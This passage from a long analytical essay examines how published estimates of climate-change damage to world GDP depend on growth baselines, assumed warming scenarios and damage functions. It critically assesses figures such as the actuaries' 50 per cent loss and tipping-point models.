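| 2070 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2070 | 2% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2070 | 3% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 2100 | 1% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2100 | 2% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2100 | 3% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year but loses half its output to climate damage would still be slightly larger in 2100 than one that grows by 2 per cent a year and loses nothing. One percentage point of annual growth, which is well within the uncertainty of every forecast above, therefore changes output in 2100 by about as much as the worst published estimates of climate damage.

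A loss L leaves the world exactly as rich as today after n years if

(1 + g)ⁿ × (1 − L) = 1

For a 50 per cent loss in 2070, n is 44 and g is 1.6 per cent. If baseline growth were below that rate, the world economy would be smaller in 2070 than it is now. For the same loss in 2100, the threshold is only 0.9 per cent, because growth has 30 more years to compound. With a 20 per cent loss, the economy would be smaller than it is now only if baseline growth were below 0.5 per cent for 2070, or below 0.3 per cent for 2100.

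These thresholds are for total output, so they don't account for population growth. Resources for the Future projects a population of slightly more than 10 billion late this century. If the population is a quarter larger than today, total output must grow by at least 2.1 per cent a year to 2070, or 1.2 per cent a year to 2100, for the average person to be no worse off than today after a 50 per cent loss. At 2 per cent growth, losing half of GDP by 2070 would leave the average person slightly poorer than today.

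### Would growth continue under severe damage?

The table takes each percentage loss from an economy that is assumed to have grown as planned. This simplification does no harm when the loss is 3 per cent, but when it is 50 per cent, the table leaves out how the economy would reach that point.

If the baseline grows by 2 per cent a year and the climate loss rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 50 per cent in 2070, the economy grows by less than 1 per cent a year from the start. It peaks around 2063 at about 1.2 times its present size and then shrinks. In 2070 it is still larger than today, as the table shows, but anyone under 30 would have known only stagnation and decline. If the loss kept rising at the same pace, the economy of 2100 would be about 30 per cent smaller than today's.

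Such losses might also prevent the growth assumed in the baseline. Stern and Weitzman made this objection to the standard models, and Burgess and colleagues find a similar contradiction in the scenarios. In SSP5 with very high emissions, today's developing regions are much richer by 2100 than today's rich countries are now, yet at least one study projects that the heat would make many of these regions uninhabitable. Burgess and colleagues also note that there is no contradiction if damage is far smaller, as other models project.

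History gives some support to the assumption that growth continues after disasters. In the data that Müller and colleagues use, average OECD income rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017, despite two world wars and the Depression. But those shocks ended, whereas warming would continue, and they left the knowledge and institutions needed for recovery mostly intact. Individual countries have also done much worse. Liberia's income fell so far that the 90 per cent range for its income 50 years from now includes levels below that of the 1960s. The assumption that growth continues is well supported for losses of a few per cent, but it is close to a guess for losses of half.

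### The same heat with a slower baseline

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's method at least allows growth to stop, because heat directly reduces the growth rate. Their results show why a percentage loss should never be reported without the baseline it is measured against.

The imaginary country that averages 25°C and warms by 4.3°C between 2010 and 2100 ends up with an income about 92 per cent below the baseline, whether that baseline grows by 3 per cent a year or by 1 per cent, because heat lowers growth by the same number of percentage points in both cases. That leaves the country slightly richer than it was in 2010 if the baseline grows by 3 per cent, but with less than a fifth of its 2010 income if the baseline grows by 1 per cent. This is why so many more countries end up poorer than today under the slow baseline.

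The world percentage can move in the opposite direction. The imaginary cool country gained 93 per cent, so the world total depends on how much of the baseline economy is in hot countries. If hot countries catch up and produce 60 per cent of it in 2100, the combined loss is about 18 per cent. If they don't catch up and produce only half, the gains and losses cancel and the world appears to lose nothing. A slow-growth scenario in which poor countries stay poor can therefore produce a smaller percentage loss for the world while leaving far more people poorer than they are now.

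## How much warming is assumed

Many of the largest damage estimates for 2100 are based on warming of 4 to 5°C above pre-industrial levels, while current policies would lead to a little less than 3°C. Part of the gap between a 3 per cent loss and a 23 per cent loss therefore comes from the assumed warming rather than from how much harm economists expect from each degree.

### From emissions to temperature

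Modellers first work out the emissions that go with a storyline, such as one of the SSPs. A climate model then estimates how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the oceans and plants absorb. The gas that stays in the air traps extra heat, which climate scientists call radiative forcing and measure in watts per square metre. The number at the end of a scenario's name is its forcing in 2100, so the 8.5 in RCP8.5 means 8.5 watts per square metre, not 8.5 degrees of warming.

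If the forcing F then stayed constant, the planet would eventually warm by

ΔT = S × F / 3.9

where S is climate sensitivity and 3.9 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C for S, a forcing of 8.5 eventually gives about 6.5°C. The world of 2100 would be cooler than that, because the oceans take centuries to heat up.

The IPCC's 2021 report, part of its sixth assessment (AR6), gives these best estimates of warming since 1850–1900, with 90 per cent ranges for the last period. The IPCC gives no figure for 2070, so that column is halfway between the two on either side:

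| Scenario | 2041–2060 | About 2070 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.6°C | 1.5°C | 1.4°C (1.0–1.8) |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.7°C | 1.8°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.4) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.0°C | 2.4°C | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 2.1°C | 2.9°C | 3.6°C (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2.4°C | 3.4°C | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

The highest and lowest scenarios differ by about 2°C in 2070 and 3°C at the end of the century, so the choice of scenario matters less for a 2070 damage estimate. The ranges also overlap, so a climate that is very sensitive to carbon dioxide could warm more under SSP2-4.5 than an insensitive one would under SSP5-8.5.

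A 20-year average understates warming in the final year when temperatures are still rising. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran SSP5-8.5 through a simple climate model and found average warming of 4.2°C for 2081–2100 but 4.7°C for 2100.

### Where current policies lead

In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their latest pledges in full, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, projects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. In late 2025, Skeptical Science gathered such projections and found central estimates from 2.4 to 2.9°C.

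The estimates have barely changed in the past year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C the year before, but part of that drop came from a change of method. Total greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Their growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

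Climate modellers have also replaced the SSP scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment, AR7. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the design of seven new ones. Hausfather ran the finished versions through 841 variants of the same simple climate model, which differ in how sensitive the climate is and how much carbon the land and oceans absorb:

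| New scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then a fall to net zero CO₂ | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Rapid cuts | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
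| Low-to-negative | Slower cuts, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | The fastest cuts that still seem plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Warming in the medium scenario passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110, so it is roughly 2.4°C in 2070. In the high scenario, warming passes 2°C in the 2040s and 3°C in the 2080s.

The highest warming scenario is now much lower than it was. In the three previous rounds of IPCC reports, the highest scenario led to 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming in 2100. The new high scenario emits about 3,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. Even SSP3-7.0, which reaches 3.7°C in Hausfather's model, is hotter than any of the new scenarios.

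The new high scenario also assumes slower economic growth than SSP5-8.5, because the modellers based it on SSP3, where incomes grow slowest. SSP5-8.5 combined the most warming with the fastest growth, so people stayed rich even after large losses. In the original income projections, average income in 2100 after a 23 per cent loss would be about $108,000 a year under SSP5 but only about $15,000 under SSP3, compared with $10,000 in 2010.

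### The argument over RCP8.5

Many of the damage figures for 2100 that attract the most attention are based on scenarios of very high emissions. They include the 23 per cent loss from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, the 18 per cent from CASGEM, the 40 per cent from Neal and colleagues and the 62 per cent from the retracted paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz.

Modellers published the RCP8.5 emissions scenario in 2011, after a decade in which emissions had grown by 30 per cent and coal use by almost half. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use increases fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places it at roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Many researchers nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the likely result of doing nothing. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers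 should stop treating the worst case as the most likely one, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, for much the same reasons. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of the use of RCP8.5, writes that they also judged SSP3-7.0 implausible (Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*). They name only SSP5-8.5 when they call the old high emissions implausible, but he is right that their new range excludes both scenarios.

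Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the new scenarios, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that RCP8.5 was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario. Its defenders add that some dangers appear only at high warming, so researchers who never simulate such a world will not find them. They also argue that extra carbon from warming soils and permafrost could bring the planet to the forcing in RCP8.5 with lower human emissions than its designers assumed.

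Hausfather's results give a rough idea of how likely 4.5°C of warming in 2100 is, since the 841 variants of his model allow for uncertainty about both climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle. The chance of reaching 4°C by then is about 3 per cent under the medium scenario, and the chance of exceeding 4.4°C is only about 5 per cent under the high scenario. Warming of 4.5°C is still possible, but it would take both a reversal of climate policy and more warming from emissions than expected.

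These odds may be too low. An ETH Zurich study, covered in IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, compares climate models with recent trends in temperature and in the heat the Earth is absorbing. The models that match best project about 25 per cent more warming for the same emissions, which would raise the medium scenario from 2.9 to 3.6°C and the high scenario from 3.3 to 4.1°C. Hausfather's model reflects the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity, which draws on several kinds of evidence. One new study is not enough to replace it, but it is a reason to treat the 3 per cent as uncertain.

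If emissions continue at the medium scenario's level after 2100, the chance of reaching 4°C rises to about 25 per cent by 2150. Under the high scenario, the chance by 2150 is about 60 per cent for 4°C and about 20 per cent for 5°C. Damage estimates for very high emissions may therefore describe possible conditions in the 22nd century better than those in 2100.

RCP8.5 is a reasonable way to test what extreme warming would do to an economy, but a poor basis for estimating what climate change will cost by 2100. Press coverage of damage studies often presents the results of such tests as forecasts. The retirement of RCP8.5 is also not mainly a success for climate policy. The new medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler than RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, but Hausfather and his co-authors credit only about 0.7°C of this to real progress in policy and technology. The rest reflects how extreme RCP8.5 was from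 the start, since the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C.

High-emissions scenarios also assume that climate change does not damage the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave the effects of climate change out of all their scenarios, and note that this matters most for those with high emissions. If very high emissions halved world GDP, the smaller economy would burn less fuel, and the planet would warm less than the scenario projects. DICE allows for this because it calculates output and emissions together. Most statistical studies take the warming as given, so they probably overstate the damage somewhat in their worst cases.

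### The same damage functions at 2.7 and 4.5°C

Applying the same damage function at two temperatures shows how much of the difference between headline figures comes from warming alone. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 2.5 per cent at 2.7°C, which is close to the warming expected under current policies, and 7.0 per cent at 4.5°C.

The estimate by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel needs a rough conversion to apply to 2.7°C of warming. The global loss they project rises almost linearly with warming, from zero at the 1980–2010 average temperature, which was about 0.7°C above pre-industrial levels. If their 23 per cent loss corresponds to 4.5°C, it results from 3.8°C of further warming, or about 6 per cent per degree. Warming of 2.7°C is 2.0°C above their starting point, which implies a loss of about 12 per cent.

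| Loss of world GDP in 2100 | 2.7°C | 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (scaled) | 12% | 23% |

The loss is 2.5 per cent in DICE under current policies and 23 per cent in the usual headline figure from Burke and colleagues, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The assumed warming explains between about a fifth and a bit more than half of this gap, depending on the temperature used for the comparison. Using 2.7°C for both removes 11 points, while using 4.5°C for both removes only 4.5. The rest of the gap comes from the damage functions. At 2.7°C, the loss from Burke and colleagues is still almost five times that from DICE.

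Within a single model, CASGEM, going from current policies to very high emissions nearly triples the loss in 2100.

The highest estimates depend much less on RCP8.5. Bilal and Känzig get their 53 per cent loss from 3°C of warming, only slightly more than current policies are projected to produce. If every further degree after 2024 takes the same share of remaining output, their loss is about 47 per cent at 2.7°C and 73 per cent at 4.5°C. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries warns of a 25 per cent loss by 2050. The University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* links that loss to 2°C of warming by the same year, almost exactly what the new medium scenario gives. Because both estimates assume warming close to mainstream projections, anyone who thinks the losses are too large has to dispute the damage assumed to result from it.

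Economists could avoid much of the confusion by reporting losses for a given amount of warming. A team led by Waidelich did this in a preprint that combines 33 climate models with estimated effects of temperature and rainfall on growth. At 3°C, the average loss is 8 per cent of GDP, rising to 13 per cent in some poorer countries at low latitudes. The IPCC also arranges published estimates by warming level in its *Figure Cross-Working Group Box ECONOMIC.1*, but according to the caption, they can refer to different years. The year matters if heat slows growth, because a world that reaches 3°C in 2080 will have lost more growth by 2100 than one that reaches 3°C only in 2100.

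### From the global average to a hot afternoon

Few people will experience the global average. Land warms faster than the oceans, and the Arctic warms faster than almost anywhere else. A common way to allow for this is pattern scaling, which multiplies global warming by a factor for each place:

local warming = k × global warming

Economists take k, the ratio of a region's warming to global warming, from climate models. If a region's k is 1.4, global warming of 2.7°C means 3.8°C there. Any estimate based on local weather needs this conversion, but damage functions that use only the global average temperature do not.

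An annual figure is still too coarse for studies that count hot and cold days. The usual shortcut is to add a region's average annual warming to each of its recent daily temperatures. Suppose a region warms by 2°C on average, but by 3°C in summer and 1°C in winter, and heat does harm only above 25°C. The shortcut turns a summer day of 24°C into one of 26°C, one degree over the threshold. With the full 3°C of summer warming, the day would reach 27°C, two degrees over, so the shortcut leaves out half of that day's harmful heat.

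Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner measured this error in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*. They used unexpected weather in 1,659 regions to estimate how GDP growth responds to daily temperatures, then applied the result to daily climate projections. In the November 2026 version, the correction lowers annual growth in the middle of the century by a further 0.052 percentage points. That is about 16 per cent of the damage estimated with the shortcut, implying that the shortcut gives around 0.33 points a year. If the extra 0.052 points persisted for 74 years and output never recovered, GDP would end up nearly 4 per cent lower.

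The correction is fairly uncertain, ranging from 0.015 to 0.088 points, or 5 to 27 per cent of the shortcut's damage. An earlier draft, *Climate Shift Uncertainty and Economic Damages* (2025), put the increase in damage in 2050 at 25 per cent. The 1,659 regions are probably much the same as the 1,660 in the retracted study, so Schötz's warning about treating neighbouring regions as independent may also apply here.

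The shortcut understates the damage in the northern mid-latitudes, where summers are warming faster than the annual average, and overstates it nearer the poles, where winters are warming fastest. Nguyen and Pienknagura (2024), in *Rising Temperature, Nuanced Effects*, also find that the season matters, with a hotter spring hurting growth more, and for longer, than a warmer winter helps it. In advanced economies, a hotter spring harms services and manufacturing as well as farming.

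Economists can easily correct most of the error by using twelve monthly warming figures per region instead of one. When Fillon and colleagues added each month's warming to the days of that month, the global bias disappeared.

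## Estimates of catastrophic loss

Weitzman's case for cutting emissions depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be and how likely they are. Researchers have tried to estimate this by simulating thousands of possible futures and by surveying experts. A group of British actuaries and climate scientists instead assumed that civilisation fails at a certain temperature and worked backwards. They arrived at a 50 per cent loss of world GDP between 2070 and 2090, one of the most quoted figures in the debate.

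### Ten thousand simulated futures

An ordinary run of an integrated assessment model uses a single value for each uncertain number, such as climate sensitivity. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each of these numbers a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer picks one value for each at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a bad outcome is an estimate of its probability.

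Modellers can include sudden events in the same way. If an ice sheet has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting to collapse each year, the chance over 74 years is about 14 per cent, so a collapse would begin in roughly 1,400 of 10,000 runs. But running a model more times won't produce a disaster that its equations leave out, and economic models often leave out tipping points.

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, tried to fill this gap. They found 52 papers that put at least one tipping point into an economic model, kept the 21 that represented the underlying physics, and built one model of eight tipping points. Some of these, such as permafrost thaw, unfold gradually, while others are sudden events that become more likely each year as the planet warms.

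The main version assumes moderate emissions and 10,000 runs. The table shows how much each tipping point changes the average social cost of carbon:

| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane escaping from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Carbon from thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
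| A more variable Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic currents | −1.4% |
| Changing feedback from melting ice and snow | −1.7% |
| **All eight** | **+24.5%** |

Together they raise the social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 a tonne. The estimate for seabed methane is the largest of the eight and one of the least certain, ranging from 4 to 49 per cent depending on how much gas escapes.

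The average increase in the social cost of carbon is higher than the median because a few runs produce very large increases. The median increase is 18.8 per cent, but in the worst 0.5 per cent of runs it is more than 132 per cent. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emissions scenario and other modelling choices, the average increase rose to 42.8 per cent, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about 10 per cent of runs.

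The 10 per cent chance of doubling is a real probability only if the modellers chose realistic ranges for their inputs. A doubled social cost of carbon is also far from implying economic collapse. At $104 a tonne, it would still be well below the $185 that Rennert, Errickson and colleagues estimated without modelling most of these tipping points.

Much depends on whether damage persists. In this model, each country starts the year with an income of

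φ × last year's baseline income + (1 − φ) × last year's actual income

The parameter φ is the share of each year's damage that disappears by the next year, so damage is a pure level effect when φ is 1 and a pure growth effect when φ is 0. The main version sets φ at 0.5, and a constant yearly loss then builds up to about twice its original size before it stops growing. When φ is 0, the accumulated loss keeps growing, the social cost of carbon reaches thousands of dollars a tonne, and tipping points raise that cost by another 87 per cent.

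### Is the damage implausibly small?

Steve Keen and several co-authors replied in the same journal that these estimates "cannot be reconciled with the scientific literature". They found it hard to believe that such large changes to the planet would cost so little. They objected in particular to a graph of the damage from tipping points at each level of warming, and to how the model values harm outside the market economy, such as damage to ecosystems.

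In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) explain that the graph shows only the extra damage from tipping points, on top of the much larger damage from warming itself, and that most of their results exclude non-market harm. They partly agree with the main complaint and call their numbers "probable underestimates", because the model lacks some tipping points, some links between them and some of the ways they could do harm. They add that the damage would be far larger if warming permanently slowed growth, but that the latest evidence does not support such an effect.

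The reply deals with the details better than with the main objection. In the model, tipping points do most of their harm by raising temperatures or sea levels, which conventional damage estimates then convert into lost income. Slower Atlantic currents therefore appear as a small benefit, because they cool some countries that would otherwise be too hot. But *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a complete shutdown of those currents, combined with 2.5°C of warming, roughly halves the land suitable for growing wheat and maize. A shutdown is more extreme than a slowdown, but a model that counts only temperature would miss most of this kind of harm from either.

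The Amazon's estimated effect is tiny for a similar reason. Dietz and colleagues count only the carbon that a dying forest would release, equal to about five years of current emissions, because earlier studies had not estimated any other costs. The 24.5 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of what economists had managed to model by 2021, but not of the full cost of tipping points.

### Asking economists and climate scientists

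Surveys can cover harms that nobody knows how to model, because experts can allow for them in their answers. In a survey published in 2021, Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of New York University asked 738 economists who had written about climate change for their views on climate policy and how much output the world would lose at different levels of warming. The economists expected that if warming continued on its current path, it would cause damage of about $30 trillion a year by 2075, or 5 per cent of projected GDP. Their damage estimates rose steeply for warming of 5°C and 7°C.

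The two figures for 2075 imply a world economy of $600 trillion, about six times its size in 2021. That would require growth of about 3.4 per cent a year, although part of the apparent increase may come from adjusting GDP for price differences between countries. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, a 5 per cent loss in 2075 would be about $14 trillion. The percentage is therefore more useful than the dollar figure.

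Economists who study climate change probably worry about it more than others do, and those who worry most may have been more likely to answer. Few of them would have estimated total damage themselves, so many were probably repeating or adjusting the same published figures. The answers for 5 and 7°C of warming are largely guesses. A typical answer also gives little information about the chance of a very large loss. Estimating that chance would require asking each economist for a probability.

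In February 2026, the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, published a survey of 68 climate scientists about how to improve damage functions. According to Altiorem, the scientists' priorities were extreme weather, tipping points, thresholds for collapse and measures of harm other than GDP. They also preferred ranges to single estimates. The accompanying report recommends that the central-bank scenarios show a loss of 44 to 88 per cent at 3°C of warming.

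Even the low end of that range is about five times the average of 8.5 per cent that economists gave for 3°C in one of the recent surveys. The 44 to 88 per cent range appears to come from a proposed damage function, which combines several formulas and limits them with assumed thresholds for collapse, rather than from the scientists' own predictions. The survey supports including more kinds of harm, but it gives much weaker support for these percentages.

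Neither group has all the expertise needed. Climate scientists know better than economists what a 3°C world would be like physically, but that is not enough to judge how far trade, migration or new technology would limit the economic loss. A survey in which both groups answered the same questions and could challenge each other's answers would be more convincing than either of these.

### Working backwards from ruin

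The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) became involved because pension funds were publishing surprisingly low estimates of climate risk. One estimate was that warming of 3°C or more would lower a large British investor's returns by only 0.1 percentage points a year, less than an orderly switch to clean energy would.

Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, proposed a reverse stress test. An insurer that uses this technique starts from its own bankruptcy and asks what could cause it. Trust, Joshi and colleagues started from the destruction of the whole economy, which they assumed would happen at 4, 5 or 6°C of warming. They then drew a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, from today's small losses up to 100 per cent:

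L = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − m)))

L is the share of GDP lost, T is warming, m is the warming at which half of GDP is gone, and k sets how steep the curve is. If ruin comes at 6°C, the loss at 3°C is about 30 per cent. If it comes at 4°C, the loss at 3°C is about 80 per cent. If "ruin" means a loss of 99 per cent, those points are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately:

| Warming | Ruin at 6°C | Ruin at 4°C | DICE-2023 |
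|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2°C | 7% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 30% | 80% | 3.1% |
| 4°C | 72% | 99% | 5.5% |

The two curves are almost identical at 1.2°C, roughly the warming when the proposal appeared, so the damage observed so far cannot show which, if either, is right. The losses at 2 and 3°C depend almost entirely on the assumed temperature of ruin and the shape of the curve. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* acknowledges this and states that the method does not model individual risks. In an earlier report for Carbon Tracker, Keen had used a logistic curve to extend current climate damage into the future. He credits the climate scientist Timothy Lenton with developing the idea for the actuaries.

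To turn temperatures into dates, Trust, Joshi and colleagues assumed that the world would warm by about 1°C every 30 years, passing 2°C by 2050 and 3°C by 2080. The reconstructed curves reach a 50 per cent loss at about 2.6 and 3.5°C, or in about 2067 and 2094 at that rate of warming. These dates are close to the published range of 2070 to 2090.

The result also depends on the warming path. In Hausfather's medium scenario, which assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, warming passes 2.6°C around 2080 and is only about 3°C in 2110. With the same curves, the 50 per cent loss would come between about 2080 and some time in the 22nd century.

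### What the 50 per cent refers to

The figure attracted little attention until January 2025, when Trust, Saye and colleagues repeated it in *Planetary Solvency*. They took it from the 2023 proposal and did no new modelling of it.

The loss is a share of what the economy would otherwise produce in that year, because damage functions are defined this way. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* also suggests measuring losses against a world that reaches net zero emissions, instead of one without climate change. Neither baseline is today's GDP. With baseline growth of 2 per cent a year, a 50 per cent loss in 2070 would leave the world economy at about 1.2 times its current size.

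The estimated loss of GDP would reach 50 per cent in 2070 at the earliest and 2090 at the latest, and the method does not assume that the whole loss happens between those dates. In the press release from IFoA (2025), however, the lead author, Sandy Trust, describes the result as a "50% GDP contraction between 2070 and 2090", which sounds like an economy halving in 20 years. Zemo Partnership interprets it this way in its headline, *Global GDP could fall 50% over 20 years without climate action* (2025).

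The same method can still produce a collapse in output to below today's level. With baseline growth of 2 per cent and 3°C of warming, the economy in 2080 would be about twice its present size if ruin comes at 6°C, but little more than half its present size if ruin comes at 4°C. The method does not show which threshold is more likely.

The 50 per cent loss has no probability attached. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* suggests at least a 20 per cent chance that greenhouse gases already in the air have put the world on course for 5°C or more of eventual warming, though much of it could take centuries.

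*Planetary Solvency* rates "decimation" (a loss of at least 10 per cent of GDP) or "catastrophic" losses (at least 25 per cent) by 2050 as "possible", which it defines as a probability of 40 to 60 per cent. The rating is the authors' judgement. They support it with an estimate of a 19 per cent loss by mid-century from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, who have since retracted their paper. The widely reported 25 per cent loss by 2050 therefore seems to be the lower limit of a severity category, not the output of a model.

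A later note on the web page for the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* says that these categories are not forecasts and warns against reading across the table, where one row contains 2°C of warming by 2050, a 25 per cent loss of GDP and more than 2 billion deaths. The page still includes the warning of a 50 per cent loss, and the University of Exeter has said that the team "predicted" that figure.

*Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same damage curves but argues that the planet will warm faster. Pollution particles have cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C, and this cooling is shrinking as the air gets cleaner. If the particles hid more warming than scientists thought, the climate may also be more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The paper suggests that climate sensitivity could be near or above 4°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C.

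If the planet warmed by 0.4°C per decade from today's 1.4°C, the reconstructed curves would reach the 50 per cent loss sooner, in about 2055 and 2078. *Parasol Lost* gives no new dates and places the loss only "later in the century". It also reports a separate scenario from Britain's Climate Financial Risk Forum, again severe by design, in which world GDP actually shrinks by 15 to 20 per cent over five years.

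*Parasol Lost* also concludes from its curves that climate damage would overwhelm economic growth of 3 per cent a year between 1.5 and 2°C of warming. This seems to confuse the total loss with its annual increase. The reconstructed curves pass a total loss of 3 per cent at about 1.5°C, but growth would stop only when the loss increased enough each year to cancel that year's growth. With 1°C of warming every 30 years, this would happen at about 2.3°C on the steeper curve and 3.5°C on the gentler one.

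### Should governments plan for a 50 per cent loss?

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) apply the same reasoning to the climate in *The risk of climate ruin*. They suggest that governments decide how much risk of the very worst outcome they will accept, and limit emissions accordingly.

Trust, Saye and colleagues argue that it is prudent to start from the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only when evidence shows it is too high. They have good reason to distrust the low estimates, which leave out many of the worst risks. A model that excludes tipping points, conflict and mass migration because they are hard to measure in effect treats their cost as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

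Other methods also produce losses of about 50 per cent. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* cites a projection that assumes heat slows growth and puts the loss at 63 per cent by 2100. Under the same failed climate policies, the Kalkuhl and Wenz function, which the central-bank scenarios used at the time, gives 10 per cent. Bilal and Känzig reach 53 per cent with a different method. These results depend on disputed assumptions about persistence and global temperature, but they at least start from measured effects of heat on output.

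A regulator can require protection against a 1-in-200-year loss because insurers have estimates of how likely losses of different sizes are. Nobody has estimated the probability of the 50 per cent loss, which weakens the insurance comparison, since that loss could be a 1-in-2 or a 1-in-2,000 outcome. If planners always start from the highest estimate, one badly flawed paper can also determine the plan until somebody finds the mistake.

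Rebonato (2023), in *Portfolio Losses from Climate Damages*, agrees with the actuaries that pension funds have received implausibly mild estimates. But he does not think severe estimates should replace them, because too much caution can also cost investors money. He argues that decision-makers need at least a rough probability for each outcome, and that a useful reverse stress test must find the most likely route to disaster. The IFoA assumed the disaster and filled in the years before it, so its curve does not show how the disaster would come about.

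Rebonato's position seems right. A bank or government can reasonably ask whether it would survive a 50 per cent loss, and this might reveal weaknesses that milder scenarios would not. But anyone who calls the figure a prediction, or uses it to calculate the benefits of climate policy, is treating an assumption as a finding.

### Collapse without a percentage

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that climate change could cause societies to collapse or humans to die out. It doesn't estimate the probability or cost of either outcome. It proposes a research programme on how warming could cause mass extinctions or mass deaths, how one crisis could lead to others through war or financial failure, and how to combine the evidence.

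They define societal collapse as severe political fragmentation or state failure, together with a rapid and lasting loss of capital. They define "global decimation" as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophe but deny that it gets too little attention. They point to the heavy use of RCP8.5 in research and IPCC reports, and warn that exaggerating the likelihood of catastrophe has done harm in the past. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in the title of their *Reply to Burgess et al*, call these risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

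Both sides have a point, because there can be too many studies of RCP8.5 and still too few of catastrophe. Economists have published many estimates for RCP8.5, but most apply an ordinary damage function to a very hot future without examining whether governments, food supplies or banks would keep functioning.

The hardest part of the case for collapse is explaining how it would happen. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* suggests the loss of insurance as one possible cause. Insurance leaders have warned that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C of warming, and without insurance, lending and investment might stop. But as *Parasol Lost* acknowledges, a large share of humanity has no insurance now. Those people live in economies that still function, though many are poor. Governments could also take over some of the risk.

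Direct losses are still small. Insured losses from natural catastrophes rose from $77 billion in 2015 to $145 billion in 2024, partly because there was more property to insure. If they grew by 6 per cent a year until 2100 while the world economy grew by 2 per cent, they would reach only about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Total losses would be higher because much of the damage is uninsured, but a loss of half of GDP would require disasters to set off much larger failures elsewhere.

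Food shortages are a more plausible route to catastrophic loss. If Atlantic currents shut down and large areas became unsuitable for wheat and maize, the harm would spread far beyond farming. The size of the loss would depend on how quickly this happened, whether farmers could plant other crops or move production, and whether governments kept exporting food during a shortage. A slow decline in harvests might be expensive but manageable, while several failed harvests in a row could cause famine and war even if there were still enough food worldwide.

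## Whether the IPCC understates economic damage

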